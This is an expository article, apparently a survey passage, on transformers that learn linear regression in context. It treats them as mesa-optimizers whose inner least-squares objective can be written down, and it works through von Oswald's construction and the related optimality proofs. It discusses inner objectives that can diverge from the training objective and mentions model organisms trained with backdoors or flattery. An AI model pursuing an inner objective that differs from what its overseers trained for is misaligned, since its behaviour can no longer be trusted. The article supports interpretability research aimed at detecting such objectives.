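# Transformers that learn linear regression in context, as mesa-optimizers with a known objective

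## Mesa-optimizers, in-context regression and the idea of a known inner objective

Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer learns in context when it performs a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. From 2022 on, several groups of researchers trained small transformers to do linear regression this way. They found that some of them carry out something very close to gradient descent on a squared-error loss within a single forward pass, from prompt to prediction. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for reducing a model's error by repeated small steps. A network that runs such a procedure is a candidate for what AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer that is itself the product of optimization. The regression networks are unusual among the candidates because researchers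 can write a formula for what the inner process optimizes.

### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns only internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Similarly, an image classifier has low error because of its training, and it generally does no optimizing of its own when it classifies a picture.

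Training is an optimizer under this definition. It searches over settings of the weights, and the loss it minimizes is the base objective. If the resulting network also runs an optimization process when someone uses it, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the function it optimizes is its inner objective ("mesa-objective" in the 2019 paper). No programmer specifies the inner objective. Training retains whichever one produced good scores on the base objective, so the inner objective can differ from the base objective. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" work equally well as objectives in these mazes, but they lead to different places in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

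The same paper distinguishes a system's inner objective, which its own algorithm uses, from its behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would reconstruct from its actions. Arguably everything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, if only the trivial one of doing what it does.

All this was theoretical in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that producing it in an existing system would probably take an artificial set-up. In-context regression turned out to be roughly the kind of set-up they had in mind. They also warned that, without a general and precise definition of "optimizer", it would be hard to judge whether a given network was one, and researchers still disagree about whether the smallest regression networks count as optimizers.

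### Why a known objective is worth having

An objective-recovery method takes a trained network and estimates the objective it optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues said such a method would help with the risks they described. Checking its estimate requires a network whose objective is known from something other than its behaviour, because many objectives fit the same behaviour, as the red doors illustrate.

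The Alignment Forum post *High level interpretability* shows how difficult it is to identify a network's objective from its activations. It describes experiments on networks that steer a mouse through mazes, using probes, simple models that try to predict a quantity from a network's internal activations, to locate objects in the maze. In the middle and later layers of a network that heads for cheese, the probes located the cheese better than they did in an untrained network or in one that heads for the top right corner. The position of a red gem, which the cheese-seeking network has no use for, was about as hard to extract as from the untrained network. These results fit the hypothesis that the network pursues cheese, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that it avoids cheese, since avoidance also requires the cheese's location. The post acknowledges that the method cannot tell the two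 apart. The method also relied on knowing the possible targets beforehand. An objective with a known formula allows a stricter test, because a method that recovers it with the wrong sign has given a wrong answer.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, also need known explanations to test their methods against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists comparison with a ground-truth explanation as one way to validate a method. One source of ground truth is *Tracr* (2023), a tool that compiles readable programs into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that compiled weights look quite unlike those that gradient descent produces, so a method may pass or fail on them for irrelevant reasons. It therefore uses transformers trained to implement a known circuit, whose weights are closer to those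 of ordinarily trained transformers.

Another source of test cases is the model organism, a network that researchers train to show some behaviour, such as a backdoor or flattery of the user. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared training recipes and concluded that the recipe affects what one can infer about an interpretability method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports a strong dependence on training methodology. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem in the field.

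Regression transformers have an advantage over both sorts of test case. They learn their algorithm through ordinary training, without anyone specifying it, yet the problem they solve is simple enough to analyze exactly. Their weakness, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes to toy models in general, is that methods that succeed on them may fail on the larger systems that matter for safety.

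### The regression task

The set-up goes back to Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Each task has a hidden weight vector $w_*$ with $d$ entries, drawn at random. The prompt contains $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a random input and $y_i = w_*^\top x_i$ is its label, followed by a new input $x_q$. The pairs are the context and $x_q$ is the query. The network, with weights $\theta$, outputs a prediction $\hat y_\theta$ for the query's label, and training minimizes the expected squared error over tasks:

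$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat y_\theta(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_q) - w_*^\top x_q\right)^2\right].$$

This is the base objective. Every training step uses freshly drawn tasks, so no single weight vector is worth storing in $\theta$. (Garg and colleagues actually asked for a prediction after each successive example and averaged the errors; some later work scores only the final query.)

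The main network that Garg and colleagues trained had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and its inputs had 20 dimensions. Its squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 with 20 examples in the context and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the optimal method here, reaches zero error with 20. Memorizing weight vectors in training and looking up the nearest one can't explain the network's accuracy. It was trained on 32 million vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among these would leave an error of around 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well as the main one, although the best match would then leave an error of around 0.5. So the network computes its answer from the context by some general algorithm, but we can't tell which one from these error figures.

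The term "in-context learner" implies less than it may seem to. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) observes that ordinary least squares is one too, because it takes a set of examples and returns a prediction. The transformer differs in that its algorithm came out of an optimization over prompts.

### Least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step

A statistician who faced a single prompt would look for a vector $w$ whose predictions lie close to the given labels. The least-squares loss measures how far off they are:

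$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\left[(w^\top x_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (w^\top x_N - y_N)^2\right].$$

The factor in front is a convenience and does not move the minimum. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs $x_i$, and $y$ the vector of labels. If the inputs span all $d$ dimensions, the loss has exactly one minimizer,

$$w_{\mathrm{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

With fewer than $d$ examples many vectors fit the context perfectly, and the usual convention takes the shortest of them.

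Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimizes $\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$, and its solution is

$$w_{\mathrm{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. The penalty pays off when the labels contain noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the entries of the hidden vector come from a Gaussian centred at zero with variance $\tau^2$, then ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ has the lowest expected squared error of any estimator. A transformer that minimized the base objective perfectly on such data would therefore have to predict as ridge regression does. How it arrived at the predictions would remain open.

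Gradient descent reaches the minimum gradually. From a current guess $w$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w' = w - \eta \nabla L(w) = w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^\top x_i - y_i\right)x_i.$$

If the guess starts at zero, the prediction after one step is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$, which weights each label by the inner product of its input with the query.

A small example shows how much these procedures can differ. Suppose $w_* = (2,-1)$ and the context has two pairs, $x_1=(1,0)$ with label 2 and $x_2=(1,1)$ with label 1. For the query $(0,1)$, the true label is $-1$, which least squares predicts correctly. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = (1,0)$ and predicts 0. One gradient step from zero predicts $\eta/2$, which has the wrong sign at any positive learning rate, even though the step reduces the least-squares loss if $\eta$ is small. A weak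 optimizer may therefore make predictions very different from those at the minimum of its objective.

The base objective and the least-squares loss are easy to confuse because both are squared errors. The base objective is a function of the transformer's weights $\theta$. It averages over all tasks and scores the prediction against a label that is not in the network's input. The least-squares loss $L(w)$ is a function of a candidate $w$ for one task and can be computed from the context alone. The claim that a regression transformer has a least-squares inner objective refers to $L(w)$.

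### Attention, with and without the softmax

A transformer represents its prompt as a list of vectors, or tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) put each example pair into a single token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and the query into a last token $(x_q, 0)$, with a zero in place of the label. Garg and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate tokens, so the network must also match each input with its label.

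Attention layers move information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query vector $q_j = W_Q e_j$, a key $k_j = W_K e_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V e_j$. (The names are unlucky here: every token has a query vector, not just the one that holds the regression query.) The layer then updates token $j$ by adding a combination of all the values,

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\, v_i ,$$

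where $P$ is a further learned matrix and the coefficient $a_{ij}$ depends on how well the key of token $i$ matches the query vector of token $j$. Full-size layers add up several such terms, or heads, each with its own matrices.

In a standard transformer the coefficients go through a softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j)}.$$

In softmax attention, the coefficients $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so the layer takes a weighted average of the values. Linear attention drops the softmax and sets $a_{ij} = k_i^\top q_j$, so the coefficients can be negative or arbitrarily large. The update is then a sum of products, which is easy to analyse and has the same form as the one-step prediction above, a sum of labels times inner products. Von Oswald and colleagues used this similarity to show that one layer of linear attention can perform a gradient step. Practical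 language models mostly keep the softmax, so linear attention is less faithful to them, but *Context Collapse* (2026) still uses linear transformers on linear regression as its analytically tractable setting.

### What "known" can mean

Researchers can learn an inner objective by reading it from the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down matrices with which a linear attention layer performs gradient descent on the least-squares loss, then trained such a layer and compared the two. Different matrices can give the same layer, because only certain products of them affect the output, and one product can grow while the other shrinks by the same factor. After correcting for this, they found that the trained weights matched the construction. Because the weights determine the output on every input, this knowledge also covers untested inputs. However, the method works only for networks small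 enough to analyze algebraically, and even with an exact formula for the output, researchers can still disagree about which objective, if any, the network is descending.

For larger networks, the evidence mostly comes from behaviour. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) measured the average squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of a textbook algorithm over many prompts. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, a 16-layer network agreed with least squares to within 0.01 on this measure for almost any number of examples, and with fewer than eight examples it followed the shortest-vector convention. When the labels were noisy, the ridge penalty that best described the network was the one that minimizes expected error. These results are good evidence about what the network predicts on prompts of the tested kind,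 but the measure can't distinguish a network that descends a loss step by step from one that evaluates the closed-form solution. In the 2019 terminology, the comparison therefore bears on the behavioural objective and only indirectly on the inner one. A mismatch wouldn't settle the inner objective either, as the prediction from a single gradient step in the two-example case shows.

In the remaining case, a designer writes the objective into the architecture. In *Optimization Encoders* (2026), a paper on networks that represent signals, the inner process updates a representation $z$ by the explicit rule $z^{k+1} = z^k - \alpha \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{in}}$, while outer training minimizes another loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$, which may express a different task. The network clearly optimizes something, but it is not a mesa-optimizer in the original sense, which covers only optimizers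 found by training. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, an agent with tree search built into it, as an optimizer "by design". Training can also change the objective that the designer wrote. *Deep Unfolding* (2025) reviews networks that turn a fixed number of iterations of a solver into layers, and in one variant training adjusts the objective at every iteration, so that the network learns "both how to optimize and what to optimize". The designer of such a network knows the form of the inner objective but has to look at the trained parameters to learn the rest.

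## One layer of linear attention as one step of gradient descent

A linear attention layer takes in tokens and outputs tokens, so it has no obvious place to store or update a regression vector $w$. In December 2022, von Oswald and colleagues got around this by keeping $w$ fixed and changing the labels instead. Their construction uses one layer and is simple enough to compare with trained weights entry by entry. Akyürek and colleagues had a different construction at about the same time, but it needs several full transformer layers for a single gradient step, and it was unclear whether training would produce it.

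### From a change of weights to a change of labels

Let $\Delta w = -\eta\nabla L(w)$ be the change that one gradient step on the least-squares loss makes to $w$. Put the new vector into the loss and regroup the terms:

$$L(w+\Delta w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left((w+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(w^\top x_i - (y_i-\Delta y_i)\right)^2, \qquad \Delta y_i = \Delta w^\top x_i .$$

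The middle expression applies the step to the vector. The last one leaves the vector unchanged and instead subtracts from each label the amount that the step would have added to its prediction. Both give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between predictions and labels.

The query has no label, so the label slot in its token is empty. The gradient step adds $\Delta w^\top x_q$ to the query's prediction. A layer that subtracts $\Delta w^\top x_j$ from the label slot of every token $j$, including the query's, therefore takes a gradient step on the context and records the step's effect on the query at the same time.

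Von Oswald and colleagues gave matrices that do this. For a starting vector $w_0$ they are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

The key and query matrices blank out the label and keep the input, so the attention coefficient between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the plain inner product $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix turns token $i$ into $(0,\; w_0^\top x_i - y_i)$, which is the error that $w_0$ makes on example $i$. The layer therefore adds to the label slot of token $j$

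$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_0^\top x_i - y_i\right)x_i^\top x_j = -\Delta w^\top x_j ,$$

and this is the required change. To read out a prediction, start the query's label slot at $-w_0^\top x_q$. After the update it holds $-(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_q$, and a flip of the sign gives the prediction of the updated vector.

In general, the sum must exclude the query token, which is not a training example. When $w_0=0$, the token can stay in the sum because its label slot starts at zero and its value vector is also zero. This case is the relevant one below because the trained layers start from small weights and the implied $w_0$ stays close to zero.

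### A worked example

For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the true weight is 2, so a query at 3 has the true label 6. At $w=0$, the loss is $\frac14(2^2+4^2)=5$ and its gradient is $-\frac12(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)=-5$. One step with $\eta=0.1$ gives $w=0.5$, which reduces the loss to 2.8125 and gives a prediction of 1.5 at the query.

The attention layer receives the tokens $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,0)$. The values of the two context tokens are $(0,-2)$ and $(0,-4)$. The query token's coefficients are $1\cdot3=3$ and $2\cdot3=6$, so the sum in the label slot is $3\cdot(-2)+6\cdot(-4)=-30$. Multiplying by $\eta/N=0.05$ gives $-1.5$, and flipping the sign gives $1.5$, the same result as gradient descent.

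The same layer turns the context tokens into $(1,\,1.5)$ and $(2,\,3)$. With the weight still at 0, the loss on these new labels is $\frac14(1.5^2+3^2)=2.8125$, which again matches the loss that gradient descent reached. A second layer could take another gradient step from these tokens.

### The trained layer against the constructed one

The construction shows only that a linear attention layer can take a gradient step. To test whether training produces a layer that does, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on tasks with 10 input dimensions and 10 examples. The inputs were uniform on $(-1,1)$, the hidden vector came from a standard Gaussian, and the labels had no noise. They trained the layer with Adam, using a fresh batch of 2,048 tasks at every step. They compared it with the constructed layer with $w_0=0$, whose only free parameter is the learning rate, which they set to the value with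 the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

The trained layer and the constructed layer had the same loss, but both were far from solving the regression problem. A short calculation shows that, for data of this kind, the best single gradient step leaves about half of the variance of the query's label unexplained, whereas least squares on ten noiseless examples would leave none.

Two layers can have equal losses but make different predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also measured the distance between the layers' predictions on 10,000 new tasks. They then compared the layers' sensitivities, the derivatives of their predictions with respect to the query input. Both layers are linear in the query, so each derivative is the regression vector that the layer has in effect built from the context. After training, the cosine similarity of the two vectors was almost 1, and the distances between the vectors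 and between the predictions were close to zero. The agreement held over a wide range of training settings.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained and constructed weights by averaging them. Averaging usually damages a network unless the two sets of weights correspond, and a difference in scale alone is enough to cause damage. For example, if one layer has the factors 2 and ½ and the other has 1 and 1, both products are 1, but the averaged factors, 1.5 and 0.75, multiply to 1.125. Before averaging, they therefore divided the trained product of key and query matrices by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the product of projection and value matrices by the same number. The averaged layer then had the same loss as the two original layers. The match is also visible in a plot of the rescaled matrices.

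They also tested both layers on data unlike the training data. Widening the input range from $(-1,1)$ to $(-\alpha,\alpha)$ made both layers worse at the same rate. The layers get worse because the learning rate suits only one scale of inputs. Doubling the range quadruples the effective step size, which in this set-up gives worse results than predicting zero for every query. Scaling the hidden vector by $\alpha$ also gave matching losses, but this is a weaker test because it multiplies all the labels by $\alpha$, and the squared error of any learner whose predictions are proportional to the labels then grows by a factor of $\alpha^2$. A stronger test used inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which had occurred in training, and the two losses stayed almost identical.

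The last comparison repeatedly applied the trained layer, which had been optimized for a single use, and the layer that implements gradient descent. Both quickly diverged. A step length that is best for one application is too long in some directions of some contexts, and each repetition multiplies the error in those directions. When von Oswald and colleagues damped the updates by multiplying each one by 0.75, the loss fell steadily and equally for both layers over 50 applications. At some other damping strengths, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained layer.

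The match in the weights is the most informative of these results. The others are mostly checks on it, and they are useful because the match is approximate and a small discrepancy might have grown on unusual inputs.

The result depends on training with enough tasks. When von Oswald and colleagues cycled through a fixed set of 128 tasks, the trained layer did not align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000 tasks, the alignment was almost perfect. For some random seeds, the loss barely changed for a long time before dropping to the level reached by one step of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed most of these delays.

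### Which weights minimize the base objective

An experiment can't say why training should prefer this solution, or whether something better exists that the optimizer missed. Theorists settled both points for Gaussian data in the summer of 2023. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found weights that minimize the base objective exactly. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, treated noisy labels, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, followed the training process itself. All three assume one head of linear attention and tokens that hold an input together with its label. They differ in their assumptions about the data and in what they prove:

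| | Inputs | Hidden vector | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | noiseless | formula for a global minimizer |
| Mahankali and colleagues | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | Gaussian noise | every global minimizer takes one gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$ | Gaussian noise | the same, with preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
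| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ | $\mathcal N(0,I)$ | noiseless | training converges to a global minimizer |

Strictly speaking, none of the theorems covers the uniform inputs of the 2022 experiment.

The layer that Ahn and colleagues found predicts

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\right),\qquad \Gamma = \left(1+\frac1N\right)\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}\, I .$$

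The bracket is the weight vector after one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1. Multiplying it by $\Gamma^{-1}$ preconditions the step, so that it goes further in some directions than in others. This helps because, when $y_i = w_*^\top x_i$, the bracket is approximately $\Sigma w_*$, the hidden vector stretched along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Adding examples doesn't remove this distortion from a plain gradient step. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ would remove it, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ when there are many examples.

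With few examples, the bracket fluctuates from prompt to prompt, and the optimal layer takes a shorter step. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the context has 10 examples. The inverse covariance would multiply the two components by 0.25 and 1, while $\Gamma^{-1}$ multiplies them by about 0.20 and 0.63. Ahn and colleagues compare the trace term to a regularizer whose strength adapts to the sample size. If all directions have variance 1, then $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the identity, and the layer takes a plain gradient step, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, with the optimal learning rate $N/(N+d+1)$.

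The layer implements the matrix through its keys and queries. If the upper left block of $W_K^\top W_Q$ is a matrix $A$ instead of the identity, the coefficient for example $i$ becomes $x_i^\top A x_q$, and the layer predicts as if gradient descent had multiplied its gradient by $A^\top$. Ahn and colleagues left out the transpose in their general statement, and *Context Collapse* adds it. The correction changes nothing for one layer, because $\Gamma^{-1}$ is symmetric, but it can matter when several layers share their weights.

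### Why a gradient step is the best the layer can do

The proof by Mahankali and colleagues explains where the gradient step comes from. The layer's prediction is linear in the query, so for each context it amounts to some regression vector $v$. With standard Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the base objective can be rewritten as

$$C + \mathbb E\,\lVert v - w_{\mathrm{ridge}}\rVert^2 ,$$

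where $C$ is a constant and $w_{\mathrm{ridge}}$ is the ridge solution with penalty $\sigma^2$. Training thus pushes the layer towards ridge regression. The layer can't get there, because the ridge solution contains the inverse of $X^\top X+\sigma^2 I$, and one pass of linear attention only adds up products of the entries of its tokens.

Two symmetries then determine the best substitute. Reversing the signs of the hidden vector and the noise reverses every label and yields an equally likely prompt, so all terms with an odd number of label factors average to zero. Rotating the inputs also leaves their distribution unchanged, so no direction can deserve special treatment. Mahankali and colleagues use these facts to show that replacing $w_{\mathrm{ridge}}$ by $\eta X^\top y$ changes the objective only by a constant, provided that

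$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb E\left[w_{\mathrm{ridge}}^\top X^\top y\right]}{\mathbb E\,\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2}.$$

Scaling $X^\top y$ by this $\eta$ brings it closest to the ridge solution on average. The layer can produce $v=\eta X^\top y$ exactly, so every global minimizer makes the predictions given by this $v$. This $v$ is also one gradient step from zero on the sum of squared errors, though other losses have the same first step from zero. The conference version of *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) adds that the minimizing weights are not unique.

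For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, Mahankali and colleagues draw the hidden vector from $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$. A change of coordinates turns this into the symmetric problem and gives the preconditioner $\Sigma^{-1}$, up to the learning rate. Ahn and colleagues got $\Gamma^{-1}$ for the same inputs with a different distribution of hidden vectors. The optimal layer's weights therefore depend on the training distributions of both the hidden vectors and the inputs.

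The shape of the target function matters much less. Mahankali and colleagues generated labels from random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with Gaussian weights, and required only that the family of functions be unchanged by a rotation or a change of sign. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares problem, and only the learning rate can differ. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using any further structure in the labels.

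*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) studies targets that apply a fixed curve, called the link function, to a single projection of the input. It shows that linear attention learns only the linear component of that curve. If the link function is a square and the inputs are Gaussian and centred at zero, that component is zero, so the layer has nothing to fit. A linear least-squares objective inside such a network would therefore be poor evidence that its training tasks were linear.

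### Whether training reaches the optimum

The base objective is not convex in the layer's weights, so training might not reach the known minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training does reach it under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many tasks. At convergence, the layer predicts with the same $\Gamma^{-1}$ that Ahn and colleagues found.

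The proof assumes that training starts with the unused blocks of the weight matrices at exactly zero, the remaining two blocks equal in norm, and an initial scale $s$ satisfying $s^2\lVert\Gamma\rVert\sqrt d<2$. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett left open whether the result holds for other random initializations. Von Oswald and colleagues had tested a case the theorem does not cover, training with Adam from small random values in all the matrices. Together, the proof and the experiment make it fairly safe to say that ordinary training on such tasks finds the gradient step.

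The theorem also treats the product of the key and query matrices as a single matrix. Practical layers keep the two matrices separate, which can markedly change the path of training, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses separate key, query and value matrices on prompts whose input covariance is randomly rotated. If training starts from small weights and the weights that scale the labels and the output stay fixed, the other matrices have equal norms throughout, so a differential equation for their common norm describes the entire run.

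*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) may help explain the plateaus in some of the 2022 training runs. It studies one layer with several heads whose key and query weights have rank one. From small initial weights, gradient flow moves from one saddle point to the next and learns one head at a time. The gradient almost vanishes near a saddle, so we would expect the loss to stay flat for long stretches and then drop suddenly. The paper also proves that an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update, does not pass through these saddles.

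*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that in the limit, training only rescales the features along fixed principal directions, given the paper's choice of starting point. The preconditioner $\Gamma^{-1}$ does the same along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) sets up the one-layer problem with weight decay and a finite number of training tasks instead of infinitely many. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the alignment fail in this setting when there were few tasks. For softmax attention with very long prompts, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence result, and *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) recovers the direction of a single gradient step.

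### What the formula predicts on other data

The explicit formula for the trained layer lets us work out its off-distribution behaviour before running it. If the test prompt has a large number $M$ of examples, and its inputs have covariance $\Sigma'$ instead of $\Sigma$, the prediction is approximately $x_q^\top \Gamma^{-1}\Sigma' w$, where $w$ is the hidden vector of the new task.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett identify which departures from the training data still let the layer predict well. The vector $w$ can be anything, even one that was very unlikely in training. The labels can be noisy or depend nonlinearly on the inputs, and the layer still comes close to the best linear predictor if the training and test prompts are both long. The query can come from a different distribution than the context if the context is long. With a short context, such a query can make the layer fail. For example,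 if the preconditioner is a multiple of the identity and the query is orthogonal to all the example inputs, the prediction is zero.

A longer context helps only up to a point. The expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by a term of order $1/M$ and another of order $1/N^2$, where $M$ is the length of the test prompt and $N$ that of the training prompts, so the second term remains however large $M$ becomes. For example, a layer trained on prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with unit-variance Gaussian inputs, has a learning rate of $10/21$. Given a million examples, it would still predict slightly less than half of the correct value, whereas least squares would find the exact answer from ten. This follows from taking a single gradient step with a fixed learning rate, though someone who knew only that the layer "does regression" would not expect it.

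The layer's predictions get worse when the distribution of the example inputs changes. If $\Sigma'$ is four times $\Sigma$, the predictions are four times too large relative to those in training. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this deterioration when they widened the input range. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett tried to fix it by training on prompts with many different covariances. They proved that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but that the resulting layer still fails under such shifts because one fixed matrix cannot be the inverse of every prompt's covariance.

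## Whether the one-layer network contains a least-squares objective

The formula for the trained layer determines its prediction on every prompt but does not determine an objective, because descent on quite different functions leads to the same formula. Researchers also disagree about whether a layer this simple optimizes anything.

### Objectives that share a first step

Suppose we reward predictions only for pointing the same way as the labels:

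$$D(w) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, w^\top x_i .$$

This is the dot-product objective. It carries no penalty for overshooting, so it generally has no minimum: once a vector $w$ scores well, $2w$ scores twice as well. Its gradient and that of the least-squares loss are

$$\nabla D(w) = -\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \nabla L(w) = -\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i + \frac1N\sum_i (w^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

The extra term in $\nabla L$ contains the current predictions $w^\top x_i$. At $w=0$ these are all zero, so the two gradients are equal and one step on either objective gives $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The trained layer takes one step from zero, so its predictions are equally consistent with both objectives. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) compares the same two gradients in layers that update a small internal model while they read a sequence. In those layers, the extra term lets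 the model revise what it stored earlier by subtracting part of its current prediction before it writes a new value.

The example with the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ shows how the objectives separate later. The true weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. A least-squares step turns $w$ into $0.75w+0.5$, while a dot-product step always adds 0.5. For a query at 3, whose true label is 6, this gives:

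| Steps | Weight, least squares | Prediction | Weight, dot product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 2.63 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 4.10 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 5.66 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The least-squares column follows a closed form that *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) gives for any number of dimensions. After $t$ steps from zero on noiseless data, the weight vector is $\left(I-(I-\eta S)^t\right)w_*$, with $S=X^\top X/N$. Here $\eta S$ is 0.25, so each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The dot-product rule happens to reach the right answer at the fourth step and then overshoots. Accuracy is a poor guide to the objective, because after two, three or four steps the dot-product rule is more accurate on a problem that least squares solves exactly.

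All objectives of the form $D(w)+\frac12 w^\top M w$, where $M$ is any symmetric matrix, share the first gradient step from $w=0$, because the quadratic term has zero gradient there. Setting $M=0$ gives the dot-product objective, and $M=X^\top X/N$ gives the least-squares loss up to a constant. Adding a multiple of the identity to $X^\top X/N$ gives ridge regression, and the multiple sets the penalty.

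One choice of $M$ makes the layer look like a much better optimizer. A gradient step from zero on any loss lands exactly on the minimum of that loss's linear approximation plus the penalty $\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert w\rVert^2$, an equivalence that Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, use to describe memory in sequence models. In the example, the function is $-5w+5w^2$, and its minimum is at 0.5. The same holds for the preconditioned layer of Ahn and colleagues. Its output $\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i\right)$ is the exact minimizer of

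$$D(w)+\tfrac12\, w^\top \Gamma\, w .$$

This is the least-squares loss with the context's own $X^\top X/N$ replaced by $\Gamma$, a fixed matrix that training put into the weights. So we can describe the layer as a weak optimizer of least squares or as a perfect optimizer of this other quadratic. The second description explains fairly directly why the layer fails when the covariance of the inputs changes, since $\Gamma$ is then the wrong substitute for $X^\top X/N$. But both descriptions give the same predictions on all data.

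It is also open whether the network descends or ascends the least-squares loss. In the example, one step of gradient *ascent* from zero gives the weight $-0.5$, and a readout that reverses the sign gives the same prediction of 1.5. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result at large scale. Networks with built-in inner gradient steps performed about as well when they were retrained with the sign of those steps reversed. Hu proved that, for dot-product objectives and under stated conditions on the architecture, a network that ascends the objective has a counterpart that descends it and produces exactly the same outputs.

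*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) gives another interpretation, for a linear attention layer that receives clean example vectors and a corrupted one to restore. It describes the layer's output as one gradient step on an energy function of the corrupted vector, with no regression weight involved. Repeated steps on that energy would shrink the vector towards zero.

### What a second pass adds

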